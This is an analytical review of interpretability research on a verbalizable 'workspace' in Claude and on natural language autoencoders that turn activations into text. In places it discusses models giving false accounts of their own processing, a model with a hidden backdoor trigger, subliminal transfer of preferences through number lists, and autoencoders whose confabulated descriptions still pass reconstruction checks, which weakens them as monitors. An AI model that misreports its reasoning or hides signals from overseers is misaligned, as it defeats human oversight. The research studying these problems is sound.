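An earlier study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the length of a line as a position on a curve. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a passage with lines of about 46 characters and asked it to continue with the same line width. Claude broke the line in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. Swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties at every position had no effect on the line break.

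When asked how long the line was, Claude answered "46", and numbers appeared at 20 positions. The same swap changed the answer to "65". When asked for only the first letter of the number, Claude correctly answered "F", for "forty-six", and the swap changed this to "S", for "sixty". Numbers appeared at even more positions for this question, though Claude didn't have to write one. Over 11 passages, the swap reliably changed both kinds of answer but did not reliably change the line breaks.

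The failed swap is weaker evidence than it seems. Exchanging two numbers that are both nearly absent from J-space barely changes the activation, so the line break was unlikely to move. The stronger evidence is that Claude broke the line in about the right place. To do so, it must have used some information about the line's length, but the lens found no sign of that information in J-space.

### What remains without J-space

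Gurnee and colleagues also removed J-space content more broadly, deleting the ten most active word directions at each position over a range of layers. They spared directions for tokens the intact model was likely to output next, so that the ablation wouldn't simply block the answer. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to almost zero, but Claude still wrote fluently and most of its predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

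The team tried the ablation on 14 tasks. Claude could still judge whether a sentence was grammatical, classify its sentiment, find an answer in a passage and answer multiple-choice exam questions. It became worse than an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at summaries, analogies, translation, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher. Its performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing down the steps means the model no longer has to hold them in J-space.

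Anthropic describes the tasks that survive as automatic and those that get worse as flexible, but the division isn't always obvious. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve J-space, and multiple-choice questions about facts did survive. Yet Claude did badly on trivia questions without a list of options. Recognising a fact may depend less on J-space than producing it does, or the trivia questions may have needed more than one step.

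Gurnee and colleagues suggest that researchers could define automatic processing as whatever doesn't need J-space. That would make the claim that automatic tasks don't need J-space true by definition, so no experiment could disprove it. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will need J-space, so their theory explains existing results better than it predicts new ones.

### Adding one way and explaining another

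A model can also describe its own processing incorrectly. Lindsey and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the total at around 92. Another computes the total's last digit, 5, from the last digits 6 and 9. Only one number from 88 to 97 ends in 5, so the two results together give 95.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added two numbers, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. That method gives the right answer, but the researchers found a different one in the network. They suggest that the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and that its own method of adding develops separately during training.

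Two kinds of knowledge are relevant here. One is arithmetic, such as the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a total ending in 5. Haiku can presumably state this if asked, since its explanation includes 6 + 9 = 15. The other is knowledge of how Haiku itself adds. The false explanation suggests that Haiku's reports don't draw on this knowledge, but Haiku may never have had it. A network can carry out a procedure without any state that represents which procedure it is using, just as a falling stone follows a law of physics without containing a record of the law.

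To show that the model has unreported knowledge of its method, researchers would need to find a state that represents the method and affects something besides the sum. For example, the state might make the model double-check large totals because its estimates of them are rough. Without such a state, the experiment shows only that a model's explanation can be unreliable, which is a serious but separate problem.

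People also give false explanations of their own behaviour. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare Haiku's explanation with cases such as visual illusions that distort what people say they see but not necessarily how they move their hands. They add that researchers have not yet documented such a split well enough in J-space.

### Unreported states and unreportable contents

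The line-break experiment shows why it matters whether "unreported" describes a state or its content. While Claude is only continuing the text, the state that represents the line's length doesn't produce a report. But Claude can easily report the content of that state, because the number appears in J-space when Claude is asked for it. Grammar works the same way. In one passage, Claude continued with the adjective "unacceptable" without the word "adjective" appearing in the lens. When Claude was asked what part of speech would come next, the word did appear, and Claude answered correctly.

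A person can also have two states with the same content. A linguist who learns the rule for adjective order from a book believes it and can explain it to her students, but she probably still orders her own adjectives with the state she had as a child. She doesn't report that older state when she teaches the rule.

Claude might likewise have one count for breaking lines and another for answering questions, or the curve might supply the number in J-space when someone asks. A researcher could test this by moving the line-breaking state to a different point on the curve and then asking for the length of the line. If the answer stayed at 46, that state would be unreported in the strict sense, because it would not affect the model's statements about the line. If the answer changed, the state would contribute to the model's reports, but only when someone asked.

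Information is unreportable for a model only if no suitable question could get the model to give it in an answer. A single failed question is poor evidence of this, because the question may be badly worded or the model may need several steps to reach the answer. None of the three kinds of information in these experiments (line length, language and part of speech) comes close to being unreportable.

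Leaving something unsaid is different from being unable to report it. The researchers asked Claude to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then began its reply for it with the option it had disfavoured. The lens showed the word "BUT" in capitals, yet Claude went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases and almost never objected. The apparent objection was in the part of the model's activity that most readily feeds into what it says, so the model could have expressed it. Calling it unreported knowledge would confuse it with a state the model can't report.

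### What the lens can miss

The lens covers only single tokens, so "prompt injection" (an attempt to manipulate a model with hidden instructions) appears as two separate words. It also gives only a list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could mean that the model represents a spider with eight legs or eight spiders. Something missing from the list may still be available for the model to report, in a form the lens can't detect.

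This especially affects the evidence about numbers. Swapping number words often failed even when the task required using the number. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude may compute with small numbers outside J-space, or may represent them with directions that don't match its number tokens. Only the first explanation would mean that Claude can't report these numbers.

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considers why the lens works in a review included in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). If many parts of a network have to read and write the same concept, it helps for them to use one consistent direction. A model often names the concept, so that direction should tend to line up with the word. A concept that only one part writes and only one other part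 reads might have a direction that only those two parts use. This would explain why the line count stays out of J-space, since, like the rat's aversion to the powder, it mainly serves one purpose.

In the same collection, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long distinguish J-space from a hypothetical "W-space" that would contain everything a model can use flexibly. J-space has separate directions for "dog", "Dog" and "chien", while W-space might have a single direction for the concept of a dog and another for "sheepdog". They find strong evidence that some representations in Claude are unusually available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single system, because the lens would tend to pick out influential directions even if each worked through its own mechanism.

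Gurnee and colleagues also leave open the possibility that some of the workspace isn't verbal. They suggest that Claude may favour word-like representations because it can only produce words, or because most of its input is words. If the reason is its output, they predict that a language model that also generates images could develop a visual part of its workspace.

Stich's two features might not always occur together. A model could have a state that it can't report but can still combine freely with other knowledge. The lens is badly suited to finding such a state because it starts from words. The two-hop experiment provides some evidence against such states, since changes outside J-space rarely altered the answer when J-space stayed fixed. But every hidden step in that experiment was something with a name, such as a spider or a country. A fair search would use problems whose hidden step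 is hard to name, such as a shape or a route.

### Outside tests of the theory

J-space draws on the global workspace theory of consciousness. The theory holds that the brain has many specialised processes working in parallel outside awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace they can all read. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version, commented on J-space at Anthropic's invitation. They think it meets one of their two conditions for a conscious machine, that information is available throughout the system, and they see early signs of the other, self-monitoring. Whether Claude has experiences is a further question, and the evidence about unreported knowledge doesn't depend on the answer.

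The paper also lists differences between the model and the brain. Human working memory is usually thought to hold three or four items, whereas about 25 word directions can be active in J-space at once. Many of those words describe the same thing, though, and later experiments found that only about six unrelated items from a list were present at a time. The brain also keeps information active through loops, while a transformer passes it forward through its layers and loops only through the tokens it writes.

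Anthropic tried versions of several tests that Dehaene and Naccache proposed and that psychologists use on people. In one, a passage mentions croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and Claude has to name either the country the passage implies or a different one. Deleting "France" from the later workspace layers made Claude less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Deleting it from the earlier layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. So Claude could name the country without the earlier J-space state, but needed that state to avoid naming it. A word's presence in J-space therefore doesn't always mean that Claude is about to say it.

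In another test, the first word of a sequence determined the last, as "violin" might determine "river", and the number of words between them varied. Preliminary results suggest that removing J-space content makes the model worse at predicting the last word when the gap is long, but not when the two words are adjacent. Dehaene and Naccache think conscious access plays a similar role in people, who seem to need it to connect two events across a delay.

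Results from open models are more mixed. Nanda considers the main claims replicated in Qwen 3.6 27B, but some of his results were weak. Swaps had a small effect on which item the model named, and the experiments on rhyming and multi-step arithmetic failed, perhaps because of setup mistakes or because the model is less capable. On two-hop questions, swapping the hidden step worked, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda thinks the questions were too easy and that pairs such as "France" and "Paris" are closely related in the model. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "capital city", swapping countries also changes the capital directly. In Claude, the earlier effect of the hidden step counts against this explanation, but the Qwen result doesn't rule it out.

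None of the experiments Nanda lists removes J-space content as a whole, so they don't test whether doing so in Qwen would harm flexible tasks and spare automatic ones. Such a test could also be hard to interpret. Suppose removing J-space content made no difference to whether a model adopted a number from its prompt. A supporter of the workspace theory could say that adopting a number is automatic, while a critic could call it a decision and count the result against the theory. To settle this, researchers would have to classify tasks as automatic or flexible before running the ablations, using a criterion other than J-space, such as how well the model uses the same information for an unfamiliar purpose.

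## Knowledge that text could not convey

In one sense, text can convey everything a language model has learned, including anything the model can't put into words, because software can print all of the model's numbers as digits. A single activation in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, which fill about six pages at five characters per number. Someone could type those pages back into a computer and restore the activation almost exactly, without learning anything about what it represents.

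### Four senses of "expressible"

Suppose a model reads an English essay and reaches a state indicating that the writer's first language is Korean. Printing the state as digits only encodes it in characters. We could more strictly require a description in meaningful sentences, from which a reader learns that the writer probably grew up speaking Korean. We might also require that the description be short enough for someone to read, or that the model itself be able to give it when asked.

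A state can meet some of these requirements but not others. A researcher could describe the state about Korean in one sentence even if the model always answered "I can't tell". The directory of ten billion people consists of meaningful sentences but is far too long to read. Knowledge is inexpressible if no text of feasible length would convey it, so neither a printout nor a model's failure to report something is enough to show whether knowledge is inexpressible.

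A text conveys knowledge only if a reader who understands the text gains that knowledge. In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment (1980), a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. A printout of a model's weights, with instructions for the arithmetic, would be a similar rulebook. With enough time, a reader could use it to work out the model's answer about the essay and still have no idea what the answer meant, so the printout would not have conveyed the knowledge behind it.

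### Can we say whatever we can mean?

In *Speech Acts* (1969), Searle proposed the principle of expressibility, that whatever can be meant can be said. A speaker may not know the right words, or the language may not have any, but Searle held that the speaker could in principle learn or invent them. He added that the resulting sentence might not affect its hearers as a poem would, and that other people might not be able to understand it.

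In *Language models and the ineffable*, Trott summarises Searle's view as saying that whatever can be thought can be spoken. Searle's principle is narrower. It covers only what speakers mean, which excludes a network state that helps predict a comma. Searle also allowed new words and set no limit on length, so his principle doesn't guarantee a text that anyone could read.

Donald Davidson's essay "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) argues against the idea that other beings might think in terms we could never translate. To treat sounds as speech, an interpreter has to connect them with beliefs and with things in the world, which is already a start on translating them. If every attempt failed, the interpreter would have no reason to think the sounds were speech. By the same reasoning, if nobody could say anything about what a network's state represents, there would be no grounds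 for saying it has content.

Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that people with a permanent mental age of nine could never understand Gödel's theorem, but would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to understand. We may be in the same position with other truths.

Davidson's argument is also weaker for networks than for speakers, because researchers can intervene on a network's states. They might find that a state carries information about a chess position and improves the model's moves, yet be unable to say exactly what it represents. That would be good reason to think the state had content, even without a complete translation. But anyone who claims that a state contains inexpressible knowledge still needs evidence of this kind, because the existence of numbers that nobody understands isn't enough.

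### Shades without names

The best-known argument that language cannot express everything we know comes from perception. Gareth Evans pointed out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that people can distinguish many more shades of colour than they have concepts for. In Christopher Peacocke's theory, part of the content of visual experience is a way of filling the space around the viewer, with surfaces at particular distances and in particular directions. A viewer can have such an experience without concepts for all these details.

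John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that someone looking at a paint sample can think "that shade", which captures the colour exactly. He required that the person still be able to think of the shade after the experience ends, if only briefly. Critics object that people can distinguish two very similar shades side by side but can't remember which was which a moment later.

The phrase "that shade" only works for a listener who can see the sample. Over the telephone, the speaker would need something like coordinates in the colour space CIELAB, which are precise but few people could picture. Text can therefore specify fine-grained content that goes beyond a perceiver's concepts. Evans and Peacocke were mainly concerned with those concepts, so their arguments don't establish that any content is inexpressible.

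Trott gives faces as another example. He has never read a description that really fits a face, unless it compares the face to one the reader already knows. He also cites evidence that some of these limits are specific to particular languages. English speakers agree much less on names for smells than on names for things they see, but the Jahai, a hunter-gatherer people, find smells as easy to name as sights.

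### What carries over to a network

A text-only model perceives nothing, so arguments about what experience is like don't apply to it. The argument from fineness does apply, because a model can have far more distinct activations than English has words. But McDowell's reply applies too. A researcher can write "the state of Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20 after it reads 'The keys to the cabinet'", and anyone with a copy of the model can reproduce that state. Like "that shade", the phrase identifies its object exactly, but only for someone with access to a sample, and it doesn't explain what the state represents.

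An ability that relies on thousands of weak cues is a better candidate for inexpressible knowledge. Suppose a model judges whether an essay's writer grew up speaking Korean or Japanese, and the two groups are equally common. It uses 5,000 independent cues, such as slight differences in word choice, and each cue separates the groups by only d = 0.04 standard deviations. If the cues follow bell curves, the best possible guess from n of them is right with probability

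Φ(d√n / 2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With all 5,000 cues, the model is right 92% of the time. A reader who learns 50 of them from a short guide is right only 56% of the time.

A model might learn 5,000 independent cues that an essay's writer probably grew up speaking Korean. That conclusion and each cue are easy to state, but a list of all the cues would fill a book, and nobody could apply it while reading an essay. In practice, then, text could not convey the ability. If most of the cues instead came from one habit, such as leaving out "the", a single sentence could replace thousands of entries.

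Trott doubts that researchers could ever test a text-only model for knowledge that can't be put into words. They have to write the test in words, and a model could in principle learn to pass any such test from text. This is a serious problem for content that nobody can state at all, but less so for the ability to recognise a writer's first language, which researchers can test with essays and one-word answers even if no short guide could teach it.

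### Turning activations into text

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to put activations into words, rather than asking what language could express in principle. The method, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains for general readers, uses three copies of one language model. A frozen copy, the target, supplies the activations. The activation verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the activation reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone.

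The target reads a passage, and software saves its activation at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through, and scales it to length one. The verbalizer then receives a fixed prompt to write a description, with the activation, scaled up again, in place of one token's embedding. It writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, which is cut off after the layer that supplied the activation, reads this description. A learned linear map plus a constant then turns the reconstructor's last vector into an estimate of the original activation.

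If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstructor's guess, the loss is the average squared distance between the activation and the guess:

L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.8 from h̄ and the guesses have an average squared error of 0.24, the FVE is 0.7.

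An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of an embedding. The researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. This typically brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, while training the reconstructor on those same descriptions. A penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to its earlier style. The finished autoencoders, for three Claude models, reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

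The loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable, so the two parts could have developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the text carries most of the information.

The researchers also edited the descriptions. At the end of a line of verse about a carrot, the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation mentioned a rabbit, apparently because Claude was going to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference to Claude's activation. When they added it strongly enough, Claude stopped ending the next line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". But the steering worked only about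 half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

Descriptions of a model's activations can also reveal knowledge that the model reports poorly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B could identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the first language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, the model did better when it read descriptions of four to eight of its activations than when it read the document itself.

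This is good evidence that a model's failure to report something doesn't make it inexpressible. However, the verbalizer is a full language model and may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Claude Opus 4.8 also did much better than Qwen3-8B using only the documents, so a more capable model could already put this information into words.

### How much fits into 150 tokens

The later experiments on Qwen2.5-7B limited descriptions to 150 tokens. Its vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so a description can carry at most

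150 × log₂(152,000) ≈ 2,600 bits

An activation of 3,584 numbers at 16 bits each takes about 57,000 bits, 22 times as many as the text. This difference in size does not by itself show that words must leave out about 95% of what the state contains.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because 57,000 bits is the space an activation takes up, not the amount of information in it. A model computes each activation from the tokens it has read, so after 150 tokens it can't reach more states than there are 150-token texts, and a copy of the input would identify the state exactly. A limit on description length only matters when the input is longer than the limit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept descriptions under 500 tokens and used texts longer than that, so their verbalizer couldn't copy everything.

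The reconstruction results also show that activations are far from random. If the 3,584 numbers varied independently and followed bell curves of equal width, the highest FVE that b bits could achieve would be

1 − 2^(−2b/3,584)

or about 63% for 2,600 bits. Actual English carries far less than the maximum, since most strings of tokens are gibberish. At 3.3 bits per token, a rough figure for illustration, 150 tokens would carry about 500 bits, and the ceiling would be about 18%. The Qwen autoencoders explain about 70% of the variance, so the numbers must vary together in patterns that the reconstructor has learned.

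The number of bits in a text doesn't measure how much knowledge it conveys. A page of random digits contains many bits but teaches the reader nothing useful, while the short sentence "two odd numbers always have an even sum" covers infinitely many cases. How much a text conveys also depends on what its reader already knows. "Joseon dynasty" is just a name to someone who has never studied Korean history, but a reconstructor built from the target model can use it to recover much of the state that the target has when it reads about Korean kings.

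For a whole model, length is a more serious obstacle. Suppose each weight in a model with 7 billion weights stored just one bit of knowledge. At 3.3 bits per token and four tokens for every three words, a person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 12 years to read it all. The model's knowledge as a whole would then be inexpressible in the same way as the directory.

### False descriptions that still work

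A high FVE shows that a text carries enough information to rebuild much of a state, but the text may be false. In a 2026 replication on Qwen2.5-7B, researchers trained one autoencoder normally and another that began with false descriptions. To write these, Claude identified important features of each text and made false statements related to them. For a passage about a Latin American textile workshop, for example, it claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

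After the first stage of training, the reconstructor explained 61% of the variance from normal descriptions but only 33% from false ones. Reinforcement learning nearly closed this gap. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 check the claims in each autoencoder's descriptions of 1,000 new texts.

| Descriptions at the start | Final FVE | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after it |
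|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

"Plausible" here means true of the text the model was reading, because nobody had an independent record of its internal processing. The replication used a small model and a fifth of the original training documents. Still, the second autoencoder worked almost as well as the first, even though almost none of the statements it produced were true.

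Other autoencoders gave similar but less extreme results. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four that Anthropic had released for open models. The text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. Yet a different language model that saw only the descriptions picked the text's real continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

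One source text said that the singer Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his name as "Kristopher Ellis" and later as "Tracy Ellzell". Both are wrong, but a reader would learn that the text was about someone's real name, and "Ellzell" has the same last four letters as "Grizzell".

A consistently false description can be as informative as a true one. If a man always says "rain" on dry days and "dry" on wet days, anyone who knows this can tell the weather from what he says. The reconstructor trains together with the verbalizer, so it can likewise learn to interpret consistent errors. The false descriptions were also partly true, because Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly. When the researchers trained an autoencoder starting from only the final paragraph of each normal description, which is about those last words, it reached an FVE of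 0.67. A few correct words may therefore explain most of the reconstructor's success with the false descriptions.

Text can also carry information that isn't part of its meaning. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, then trained another copy of the model on those lists. The second copy also came to prefer owls, though the lists never mentioned an animal. The effect didn't appear when the two models started from different base models. The lists conveyed a preference that could easily have been stated in words.

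A natural language autoencoder meets the same condition, because the verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target. Hidden signals in the exact choice of words would probably not survive translation into French, so the translation test counts against such signals in the Claude autoencoders. It doesn't count against consistent false statements, because translation would preserve them. Repeating the test on the autoencoder that started with false descriptions would help show whether it relies on hidden signals or consistent false statements.

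Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction only tests whether a text picks out the right state. They compare this with Saul Kripke's point that a metal bar in Paris once fixed what "one metre" referred to without giving its meaning. Suppose a description says that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to reconstruct the state, the second could be false without lowering the score.

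An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this argument. The true description of an activation scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it scored higher than fluent alternatives with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise describes a case in which reconstruction depends on the wording of a false claim. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, an independent version of the method, Chalnev matched 95.7% of descriptions to the right activation out of 1,000, but notes that this doesn't show the descriptions are good.

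The rate of false claims may depend partly on the training method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, whereas Lek and colleagues found that it rose as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues then changed the reward to favour descriptions that help remove noise from an activation. For Gemma-3-12B, this cut unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61% and left the descriptions about as useful. Bazzani and Mossing made descriptions more accurate by briefly rewarding true claims at the end of training. The results with false descriptions therefore show that a text can encode a state without describing it accurately, but they do not show that an accurate description is impossible.

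### What an unexplained remainder would show

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. At least some of this remainder seems to reflect limited training rather than a limit on what language can express, because the FVE rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why a description might lack useful information: the activation may not contain it, training may not reward the verbalizer for mentioning it, or the verbalizer may not yet have learned to mention it. On the questions about a book's period, for example, descriptions became less useful later in training even as reconstruction improved. Earlier descriptions had contained this information, so text could express it.

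Lek and colleagues show mathematically how a description can add information without increasing the usual reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right still average to zero, just as all four directions do. The best single guess is therefore zero with or without the description, and its expected squared error is 2 in both cases. Training on this reward doesn't encourage a verbalizer to write "horizontal", even though that one word would convey the information.

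Other tools also leave part of an activation unexplained. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a fixed list. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* finds that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the approximation's error, and that larger autoencoders mostly have high error in the same contexts as smaller ones. The error is therefore not just random noise, but it doesn't come from any limit of language, because the autoencoder doesn't use words.

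The size of the remainder doesn't show how much it matters. J-space, for example, accounts for little of the variance in Claude's activations, but Claude could answer almost no two-hop questions without it. A remainder of 30% might contain something essential, or nothing the model uses. A researcher could test this by replacing an activation with its reconstruction while the model runs, then comparing the damage with that caused by random errors of the same size.

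Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable". Their example is a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which the model may be unable to state even though other techniques can detect it. But if the trigger is a particular phrase, a researcher who finds it can write it down. The example therefore shows that a model may be unable to describe some information that text can convey.

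The evidence would be stronger if descriptions kept missing something the model needs, even after researchers lengthened them from 150 tokens to several thousand, changed the reward and allowed new technical terms. This still wouldn't be proof, because nobody can try every text. A counting argument could prove something narrower. If a model had more than 2^2,600 states that led to different behaviour, 150-token descriptions couldn't distinguish them all, though any particular state could still have a short description.

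Natural language autoencoders describe activations, not weights, so they can't show whether text could convey a model's ability to, for example, recognise a writer's first language from thousands of weak cues. To test that, researchers could write guides of increasing length and give them to a second model that lacks the ability but follows instructions well. If its accuracy levelled off far below the first model's, the guides would have failed to convey the ability. The second model might still learn it from thousands of labelled essays, which are also text. In that case, text could convey the ability, but only text too long for a person to read.
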